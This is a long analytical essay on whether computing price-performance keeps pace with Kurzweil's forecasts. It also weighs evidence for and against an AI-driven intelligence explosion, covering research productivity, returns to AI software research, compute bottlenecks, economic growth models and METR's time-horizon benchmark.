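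Part of the disagreement comes from a loose use of "exponential". When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed the exponential trends, Kurzweil answered as if Tuomi had called progress linear. Kurzweil compared a computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions a second, with a $2,000 machine that ran a billion a second. The improvement is enormous, but two data points can't show that growth was exponential, because many other curves also fit them.

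Kurzweil usually focuses on computations per dollar, which Rieber finds reasonable because most people care about what they can do for their money, not about clock speeds. But a computer needs memory as well as arithmetic. If memory gets cheaper more slowly than arithmetic, processors spend more time waiting for data, and the useful work a dollar buys grows more slowly than the number of calculations it buys.

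### The 2001 formula in 2026

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential formula to twentieth-century machines. It gives 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second per $1,000 for 2000 and 1.1 × 10^17 for 2026, and its doubling time falls from about 14.5 months to 10.5 months over those years.

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, is a convenient test case. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, puts the chip's 2025 price at $26,000, and its figures imply that each dollar bought about 610 billion bit-operations a second. An operation on 16-bit numbers, which have 16 binary digits each, counts as 16 bit-operations, so a dollar bought about 38 billion 16-bit operations a second. Kurzweil adjusted for inflation. If he used dollars of 2000, his $1,000 was worth about $1,900 at the end of 2025. That would buy 7 × 10^13 operations a second, so the formula's prediction is about 1,500 times too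 high.

Newer chips and lower precision narrow the gap. The table compares three chips with the formula's value for 2026.

| Chip and operation | Operations per second for $1,000 of 2000 money | Formula is too high by a factor of | Same, with the formula divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit | 7 × 10^13 | 1,500 | 15 |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | 1.5 × 10^14 | 760 | 8 |
| Nvidia GB300, 4-bit | 6.8 × 10^14 | 160 | 1.6 |
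| Google TPU v6e, 8-bit | 8.6 × 10^14 | 130 | 1.3 |

The last column removes the hundredfold saving from neural-network operations that Kurzweil built into his figures after 2000. It is unclear where this saving enters the formula, which passes through 2000 without a jump. Without the saving, the two newest chips are almost on the curve. In the third column, which is the fairer test, the formula is at least a hundred times too high. A 4-bit multiplication is just the sort of simple operation Kurzweil had in mind, so the last column counts the saving in the chips' performance but not in the formula's prediction.

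Even that comparison favours the chips. The speeds are theoretical maximums, and the prices leave out the rest of the server. Google's price is roughly what it pays its manufacturers, probably less than an outside buyer would pay. Chip makers also count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while one calculation in Kurzweil's sense might need both.

Kurzweil's own data show a similar gap. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that the best machine he lists for 2023 falls two orders of magnitude short of the 10^16 calculations per second that $1,000 should have bought that year. He reports an 11,200-fold gain from 2005 to 2023, but the formula requires a 220,000-fold gain.

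The chips in the table match the formula's values for 2016 to 2019. Because the curve is so steep, a hundredfold error puts computing only six to ten years behind, which is a respectable result for a forecast made a quarter of a century ahead. The more serious problem for Kurzweil is that the gap is still widening.

According to Epoch AI, the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Kurzweil's formula now requires about 120% a year. Growth has been uneven over this short period. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Taken alone, the growth since mid-2024 could suggest that computing was again keeping pace with Kurzweil's curve.

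A longer comparison, however, shows no sign of a shrinking doubling time. The GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, which is also growth of about 49% a year over nine years. The formula rises about 775-fold over the same period. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an even slower rate of 30% a year for leading AI chips.

The choice of operation affects the growth rate as well as the level. Epoch AI's unit doesn't count gains from lower precision. If a 4-bit operation on the GB300 instead counts the same as a 16-bit operation on the P100, the gain is 148-fold and the doubling time is about fifteen months. This is closer to Kurzweil's curve, but engineers can halve the precision only twice more, from four bits to one.

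Slower growth makes the dates Kurzweil drew from his curve much later. With growth of 49% a year from the GB300's 4-bit speed, $1,000 would buy his estimate of one human brain's computing power in about 2034 instead of 2023. It would buy the computing power of all human brains in about 2092 instead of 2049.

### Moore's law and the third dimension

Kurzweil's forecast that Moore's law would end by 2019 was fairly accurate if the law means that the number of transistors in a given area doubles every two years. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 has about 54 billion transistors. Its B200 of 2024 joins two pieces of silicon, each about the size of the A100 and holding about 104 billion. The number therefore doubled about once in four years instead of twice. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, because chip makers still fit more transistors into the same area.

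Moore's law lasted so long partly because a chip consists of huge numbers of nearly identical parts. Engineers only had to make each part about 30% shorter and narrower to fit twice as many into the same area. For decades, smaller transistors also ran faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. When this was no longer true, clock speeds levelled off and manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip.

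More processors help only if a computer can divide up the work. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, even a thousand processors will finish it less than ten times as fast as one. But people with faster computers often take on bigger jobs. If the extra work can run in parallel, a thousand processors can do about 900 times as much as one in the same time. Neural networks are well suited to parallel processing because they repeat the same simple arithmetic on large tables of numbers.

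AI chips take the idea further, with circuits called tensor cores that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, often at low precision. Epoch AI finds that the basic number of operations per second has risen by only about 20% a year, and that tensor cores and shorter number formats have added further gains. Kurzweil could fairly call this a new method that arrived as an old one slowed, but it has not restored the one-year doubling he reported in 2001, and his theory requires each new method to improve faster than that.

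Memory, connections and cooling also have to keep up, or a faster processor is little use. Chip makers need a growing market too, because the cost of a new factory doubles roughly every three or four years. Adoption of a product usually follows an S-curve, so companies have to find new uses for chips before the old market is full. Personal computers, phones and AI have each supplied new buyers. Steady doubling can continue as long as chips, systems and markets all keep growing, though a failure in any one would be enough to slow it, and nothing in this process shortens the doubling time.

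In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional circuits, which he expected to replace flat chips, would be common by 2009. His *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) counts this as correct because most image sensors and tiny mechanical devices on chips already used vertical stacking. It also cites a forecast that chips with one important kind of vertical connection would still have only 6% of the semiconductor market in 2015. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie called 3-D circuits "very much a niche product", though he agreed that they would spread within a few years.

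Kurzweil was right that manufacturers would build upwards, and stacking has since become normal in memory. Flash drives store data in many layers, and AI chips have stacks of memory next to the processor. But the processor's own transistors still lie mostly in a single layer of silicon, and carbon nanotubes, his favourite candidate for the next material, have not replaced it. Much of the recent gain in AI computing has come from parallel and low-precision arithmetic.

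### What a fixed ability costs

Price-performance measures how much computation a dollar buys, but most users are paying for an answer. If a program needs the same number of operations each year, a 49% annual gain in hardware price-performance cuts its computing cost by about a third. Better software can cut the cost further by getting the same answer with fewer operations, so the price of a given AI capability could fall much faster than the price of computation.

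Measuring that price is difficult because AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word, and models can use different numbers of tokens to solve the same problem. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, for a total of two cents. Its successor costs $2 per million tokens but writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, for a total of four cents. The price of a solution has doubled even though the price per token has fallen by 80%.

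*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures what it costs to run a model through a whole benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best scores kept improving, but progress levelled off among models that stayed within a fixed budget. The trend at the frontier was 48% higher before adjusting for rising cost than after, so part of the apparent progress came from spending more on each run. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, where models with small and large budgets improved at similar rates. The price of a fixed ability therefore falls at different rates for different abilities.

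A third measure multiplies a model's price per token by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tasks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) does this and adjusts for differences in quality between models. Its central estimate is that the price per completed task has risen since April 2025, but the uncertainty ranges from a steep annual fall to more than a doubling. Much of that uncertainty comes from the token counts. About two-thirds of the observations pair a price with a token count from a later date.

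This result does not refute studies that find a rapid fall in prices. Comparable research follows 87 of the cheapest models for their ability, and *The Price of Intelligence* has per-task prices for only 14 of them. Falling token prices save money for anyone whose tasks need the same number of tokens as before. They show much less about the cost of difficult work, because newer models often succeed at it by generating more tokens.

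### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions about daily life in 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil counted 147 for 2009 and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. He counts the first two groups as successes, which gives a rate of 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided the predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online. Nine of the 18 people who signed up took part. According to a second *Assessing Kurzweil* post, each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so nobody could choose the easy or interesting ones. They rated each statement as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. A second group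 of volunteers, recruited through a site called Youtopia, did the same.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers took part, and 24 of them rated every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the percentages.

| Predictions and assessors | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
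|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009, first group | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| For 2009, second group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| For 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

For 2019, the volunteers rated 52% of the statements as plainly false. No group came close to Kurzweil's 86%.

The difference arises partly because the two sides counted predictions differently. Kurzweil himself counted 108 predictions for 2009 in early 2010, then 147 in his full review later. Splitting a passage into separate statements can raise or lower his score. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which turned a failed prediction into a score of 50%. In other passages, a single wrong assumption makes several statements false. For example, the five statements for 2019 that every volunteer rated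 false all concerned lifelike virtual contact between people.

Kurzweil was also more generous about dates and wording. He counted a prediction as "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years. He defended his prediction that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry" by pointing to music players that people clipped to their sleeves. IEEE Spectrum objects that, on such a loose reading, computers had already "disappeared" into phones and other devices when he predicted in 2005 that they would. The volunteers may have erred in the other direction, since they could easily miss products that existed but were not yet well known. Kurzweil knew about more of these products, but he also had more reason to call them common.

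The volunteers' scores are more credible than Kurzweil's own because the volunteers had less at stake and did not choose which statements to rate. But the percentages don't show how good a forecaster he is, because some statements were much easier than others and nobody had asked other people in 1999 to predict the same things. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30% was much better than chance, since most detailed predictions turn out to be false.

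One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil's predictions about software had done better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition and live translation, for example, became good enough for ordinary use only a few years before 2019. This pattern is awkward for Kurzweil, whose confidence comes mainly from hardware curves. It also means that a slower fall in chip prices may not delay all kinds of software equally.

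Kurzweil's defenders often say that he is right about the direction of change and wrong only about its speed. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that many of his failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020. The lag in price-performance fits this defence but can't explain every miss. Cheaper chips would not have made people prefer virtual company to the real kind, as he predicted for 2019. Armstrong's method could test the defence. If Kurzweil is ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should score well in 2029. If change takes twice as long as he expects, they should not score well until 2039.

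## Do diminishing returns to research rule out an intelligence explosion?

Chips have kept improving, but each improvement has taken more work than the last. If AI research follows the same pattern, machines that do research might only maintain the present rate of progress, as growing numbers of engineers have done for chips. Whether this rules out an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the work gets harder compared with how fast the supply of researchers grows. Economists have measured both for several technologies.

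### The price of Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by what skilled workers earn. If ten times as many researchers achieve the same percentage growth as before, each is a tenth as productive. Across the industries, products and firms it studied, the paper found that research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply.

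Moore's law is the best-known example of diminishing returns to research. Engineers kept doubling transistor density every two years, but doing so came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year.

These figures imply a low value of β, the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, even though they seem to count against an intelligence explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast (λ = 1), β is about 0.2. Growth can be explosive when λ exceeds β, so chip research meets this condition by a wide margin.

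Chip density grew at a steady rate because each doubling needed about 14% more research effort than the one before, and the industry hired about 14% more people to do it. If the researchers had instead run on the chips they designed, each doubling of density would also have doubled their number. Twice as many researchers would then have had 14% more work to do, so the next doubling would have taken about 14 months instead of 24. This calculation leaves out the time and money needed to build new factories, but it shows that diminishing returns to research alone would not have prevented an explosion.

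Other fields look less promising. The philosopher David Thorstad gives two examples in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a paper that argues against an intelligence explosion. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60%, but growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. If we assume, for illustration, that yields were growing by roughly 2% a year, β would be about 1.6. At that value, growth in yields would have slowed even if the research force had grown in proportion to yields.

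Research productivity fell in all three fields, so the fall alone can't settle the question. If productivity halves while a technology improves a hundredfold, β is about 0.15. If it halves while the technology improves by a fifth, β is about 3.8. The answer for AI depends on whether its software has a low β, like computer chips, or a high one, like wheat.

### Have machines been improving machines all along?

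Several critics made similar objections without estimating β. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that research on the mind faces a "complexity brake", because the more closely scientists study a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They thought that human-level software would require understanding the mind in this detail, so faster hardware would not bring it on Kurzweil's schedule. Kurzweil replied with his argument from the small size of the genome, and added that the brain repeats the same structures many times.

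Much of this dispute became less relevant when companies built large language models without first working out how the brain produces language. Slow progress in neuroscience therefore held AI back less than Allen and Greaves had expected. A complexity brake could still slow AI research if each better model were harder to improve.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2017 that intelligence depends on the body, surroundings and culture in which a mind works, so a better brain would achieve little by itself. He also argued that existing self-improving systems progress only linearly. Science, for example, uses exponentially more people and money without producing important discoveries exponentially faster.

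Yudkowsky answered that the world is regular enough for one kind of mind to do well in many settings. Human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet people have used them to design spacecraft. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game within days.

The spacecraft example is a good answer to the claim that minds work only in the settings that shaped them. Go is weaker evidence because a program can play millions of games inside a computer, while a medical researcher has to wait for patients to recover. Chollet's point about science resembles the finding about Moore's law. More discoveries did not automatically create more scientists, so the history of science can't show what would happen if they did.

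Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that people have always used their latest tools to build the next ones, and that superhuman abilities already play an essential part in this work. Engineers in nearly every field rely on computers for calculations that no person could make. Vinding borrows the example of Intel from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design chips, and the better chips then run more powerful design software. Naam observed that, despite this feedback loop, Intel's growth was slowing as the company got larger.

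Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept this example, because Intel's computers took over only part of the design work. Engineers did the rest, and their number did not double with each new chip. The case for an explosion depends on whether the loop would behave differently without those engineers.

Vinding answers that other shortages would then limit progress. If a million times as many agents worked on software, they would soon need more hardware and energy, and the question would become whether the whole economy could grow explosively. Most machines that supply or use energy already reach 15% to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so even a brilliant engineer could double their efficiency only once or twice. This is a serious objection to explosive economic growth, but it has less force against a software explosion, since better programs can run on the chips and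 electricity a company already has.

### Chalmers's premises

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for an explosion in 2010 in a form that shows where diminishing returns would matter. It has three premises:

1. Human-level AI will exist before long.
2. If human-level AI exists, AI that surpasses human level will follow soon after.
3. If AI surpasses human level, AI far beyond human level will follow soon after.

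Chalmers concludes that before too long there will be AI at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. In each premise, he assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

He argues for human-level AI on the grounds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight and that people could in principle imitate the brain in a machine. He expects AI to then surpass human level because people will probably build it by a method they can improve. Ordinary reproduction also makes human-level minds, but parents can't simply improve the method to get smarter ones.

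To get from there to AI far beyond human level, Chalmers relies on Good's argument that each machine can design a better one. Repeated redesign gets that far only if the gains don't shrink, so Chalmers assumes a "proportionality thesis" (quoted in Thorstad) that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent ...".

A lot depends on the assumption that each generation improves on the last by the same percentage. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if each percentage gain is nine-tenths as large as the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence levels off at about 2.7 times where it started.

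Chalmers defends the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He argues that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that it allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability in this example, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

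Both replies are convincing and leave the proportionality thesis with little support, although they don't show that it is false. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calculates AI's rate of progress by dividing the effort put into improving it by its resistance to improvement. Bostrom gives plausible ways resistance might be low at first, such as training an AI on a much larger library. Thorstad objects that none of them shows that resistance would stay low long enough to produce a superintelligence.

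### What more researchers would change

Thorstad gives five general reasons for doubting that intelligence could grow explosively. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it, that one bottleneck can delay a whole process, that physical limits eventually stop growth, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Some of these reasons are much weaker if AI multiplies the number of researchers as well as making each one better.

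He argues that ideas get harder to find because of the problem itself, no matter who works on it, and that even a small effect becomes very large over many cycles. But the growth of an automated workforce would also compound. At the rate seen with Moore's law, after 20 doublings of chip density the next doubling is about 15 times as hard. If the number of researchers grew in proportion to chip density, there would be a million times as many of them. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would stop the explosion only if β were greater than λ, or became greater as researchers ran out of good ideas.

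The slow growth of intelligence matters less for the same reason. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponentially more computing power brought only linear improvements. This is good evidence against an explosion in which every machine has to be much smarter than its predecessor. It is weaker evidence against an explosion in the number of machines, which more efficient software can increase even if none is smarter.

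Extra researchers don't easily remove bottlenecks. As with parallel processors, if a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic, and AI might take over part of the remaining tenth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency from capability in a model where research needs many different tasks. Greater efficiency allows more AI research with the same computing power, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share never shrank, the speed of human work would eventually limit progress, even with unlimited AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports indirect evidence that an explosion could happen despite some hard-to-automate tasks, if automation advanced quickly enough.

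Physical limits also remain a valid objection, but they determine where growth must stop rather than whether it can start. Thorstad's examples are mostly about hardware, such as overheating circuits, expensive factories and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits would not prevent researchers from improving software on existing chips.

The larger the intelligence explosion someone predicts, the more evidence the prediction needs. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad is right to ask for very strong evidence for that, but a forecast that a few years of progress will happen in one year needs much less.

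### How hard is it to improve AI software?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the case where AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. They measure the returns to research by r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. This corresponds to λ/β, so r would be about 5 for Moore's law. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

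The table shows what different values would mean if the first doubling after full automation took 30 days.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Result if r never changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | About 7 doublings in the first year, then fewer |
| 1 | The same | About 12 doublings every year |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | Infinite after 167 days |
| 2.4 | 33% shorter | Infinite after 90 days |

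In practice r would fall as software approached its physical limits, so neither infinity would happen. Progress could still be fast at first with an r below 1, since seven doublings are more than a hundredfold improvement.

Three of these values come from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson report as a median of 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. Existing data on this one field are therefore consistent with anything from a slowdown to an explosion within three months.

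Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits), 1.6 for learning by trial and error and 3.5 for solving a type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson consider these less relevant to leading AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that Ho and Whitfill more recently found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

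Most of these central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence for an explosion. The estimates differ partly because some problems are easier to improve on than others, and partly because the data are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, trial-and-error learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1, and describes its measures of both research effort and progress as very imperfect.

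Progress is hard to measure because software can become more efficient, more capable or both. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the computation needed for training halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. The cost of running a model has fallen faster, halving about every 3.6 months, but part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on a halving time of about six months for both training and running. That figure leaves out many new abilities, which they think have mattered more than efficiency, so the true r could be higher.

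Effort is just as hard to measure. Suppose that AI software doubles twice a year while the number of researchers doubles once a year. Then r would be 2. But the researchers also use far more computing power for experiments than they used to. If effort including that computing power doubles twice a year, r is only 1, which is too low for an explosion. A high estimate of r might therefore attribute progress to researchers that actually came from more computing power.

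The 30-day starting point is uncertain too. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expect this to rise to many millions within a few years. But the first AI systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software reduced the computing power they need.

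In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson guesses that there is about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time. The larger outcome would need high returns to continue for much longer.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

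Automated researchers also have to test their ideas. To find out whether a new training method works, they would have to train a model with it, which takes chips. In a software explosion the number of chips is fixed, so the outcome depends on how much the researchers can make up for a lack of experiments by thinking more or better.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how readily one input can replace another. The table assumes that thinking and computing power are equally important at the start, and computing power then stays fixed while the amount of thinking increases.

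| σ | Research output after a millionfold increase in thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 88 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | No limit |
| 2 | About 250,000 times | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of computing power eventually holds research back. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and thinking can replace computing power indefinitely. But if σ is only slightly below 1, research could still speed up enormously before the shortage held it back.

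Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. As computing power gets cheaper compared with wages, companies tend to buy more of it for each employee. The more strongly they respond, the higher σ is.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, an explosion still requires λ to exceed β, as usual. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion by themselves.

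Whitfill and Wu's two methods gave opposite answers. When they counted computing power directly, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on how they calculated it. This makes thinking and computing power strong substitutes. Realistic experiments need more computing power as leading models get larger, so the two researchers also counted how many experiments close to the size of a leading model each company could run. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 or 0.42. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without more experiments.

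The results differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment, one at the scale of the latest model, rose. Companies bought much more computing power per employee as it got cheaper, as one would expect if computing power and staff are substitutes. Over the same years, the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on research computing, which they would do if they could not easily replace experiments with staff.

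The estimate near zero is the less reliable of the two. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they relied on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Dividing research computing by training computing therefore gives the same number of experiments for every company and year. The data can't show what companies do when the number of experiments changes, and Whitfill and Wu accept that this estimate could be badly wrong.

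The high estimate is not secure either. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of more than 0.6, when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards. It falls to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1, when they calculate computing prices differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, and the uncertainty is too large to say which side of it the true value is on.

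Better data would help, but researchers also disagree about what AI would do with limited computing power. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to let a company run more experiments and training runs on the same chips. In the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, more efficient algorithms don't allow extra experiments, because they improve research and training equally. An experiment still takes the same share of the computing power that a leading model needs.

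Small experiments might offset diminishing returns to research. If a test at one-thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the resources needed for one full-size test. But switching to smaller tests gives only a one-time increase in their number. To keep the explosion going, AIs doing research would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and past data on human researchers can't show whether they would.

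Besides experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists human labour, the computing power to run AI researchers and the computing power to train new models as possible shortages. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to divide them among running experiments, running AI researchers and training new models.

### Would the rest of the economy follow?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus applied the same idea to the whole economy. He points out that information can't replace food, and that producing almost anything also takes labour, energy and materials. In his analysis, growth rises without limit only if information can readily replace these other inputs, so that σ is above 1. Otherwise, information becomes so cheap and plentiful that further improvements hardly matter, and the scarce inputs limit growth.

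With a high enough σ, producers use more and more computers and software in place of labour. People can use computers and software to produce more of both, so output grows faster every year. Nordhaus ran a simulation with σ at 1.25, a fixed number of workers and a 10% yearly improvement in the productivity of capital. Growth looked fairly ordinary for decades and became explosive after about 70 years.

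He first looked at American spending in 89 categories from 1929 to 2012. If people spent a growing share of their money on goods that were getting cheaper, fast-improving industries would come to dominate the economy. On the whole, the share spent on these goods fell slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. Even a rising share would not have meant a singularity, since it would have raised growth only to the rate of the fastest industries.

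Nordhaus then made six tests of production in the United States.

| Test | Finding | Sign of a singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital readily replace labour? | σ is close to 1 and could be on either side | Unclear |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | No |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Yes |
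| Is capital growing faster than output? | No, it fell slowly relative to output after 1960 | No |
| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | Yes, though the share of computers and related equipment recently fell | Yes |
| Do official figures hide rapid growth? | Industries that use information technology show no broad speed-up | No |

For the two positive tests, he estimated how long the trends would take to reach a singularity, which he defined as economic growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth passes that level when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share was about 40% in 2015 and, if it kept rising at its recent rate, would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same share.

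These results are good evidence that no economic explosion had begun by 2015, but they are a poor guide to when one might begin. Nordhaus extends past trends at a constant rate, while an explosion would make them speed up. National statistics would also show an explosion late, because an AI company could automate its own research and improve its software very quickly, well before other industries used the results widely enough to change the country's productivity.

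The effect of cheaper computing on the economy also depends on how much more of it people buy when its price falls, which economists call the elasticity of demand. The Australian economist John Quiggin first published this point in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005). It is the main point of his 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*, which he reissued in October 2026. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) says that the review already contained the analysis relevant to the current debate about AI and growth.

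Suppose the price of computing halves every two years. With an elasticity of 1.5, each halving makes people buy 2.8 times as much, so their spending on it rises by 41%. After 20 years they spend 32 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 41% more at each halving, and after 20 years their spending has fallen to a thirty-second of what it was. Computing is then almost free, but most of the economy carries on as before.

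Quiggin calls this a knife-edge, because steady growth of about 3% a year continues only if the elasticity is very close to one. If it is above one, digital technology takes over more and more of the economy, and those parts begin to improve as fast as computers do. His example is communications, where technical progress jumped from 4% or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990.

The elasticity may stay near one if many problems become like weather forecasting, where each further improvement takes exponentially more computation. Quiggin (2012), in *Singularity review repost*, suggests that this may eventually happen. People would then buy far more computing as it got cheaper, but get only slow, steady improvements from it. Thorstad's examples of linear progress in chess and protein folding fit this suggestion.

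In 2005, Quiggin thought that the elasticity was a little above one, since information technology was taking a growing share of investment. Nordhaus's figures for six information industries partly support this. Their prices fell and their share of spending rose, but his statistical analysis did not find consistently elastic demand. The elasticity also affects the feedback loop in chip research. If it were below one, each fall in the price of computing would leave chip makers with less revenue to spend on the next improvement.

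## Is machine intelligence improving faster, and is AI itself the cause?

An intelligence explosion should show up in tests of AI systems long before it shows up in national statistics. The tests do show faster progress since 2024, but this doesn't establish that AI is speeding up its own development. AI companies have also spent far more on chips and staff, and extra spending alone can speed up progress.

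### Two measures of ability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of task an AI can complete. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The fitted curve has the form

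P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k is how sharply success falls with length. If h is one hour and k is 1, the model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person, not how long an AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes them several times faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. The people METR timed were new to each task, so they probably took longer than someone who did similar work every day.

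Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities. The writer Benjamin Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the index combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The size of a point on the index is arbitrary.

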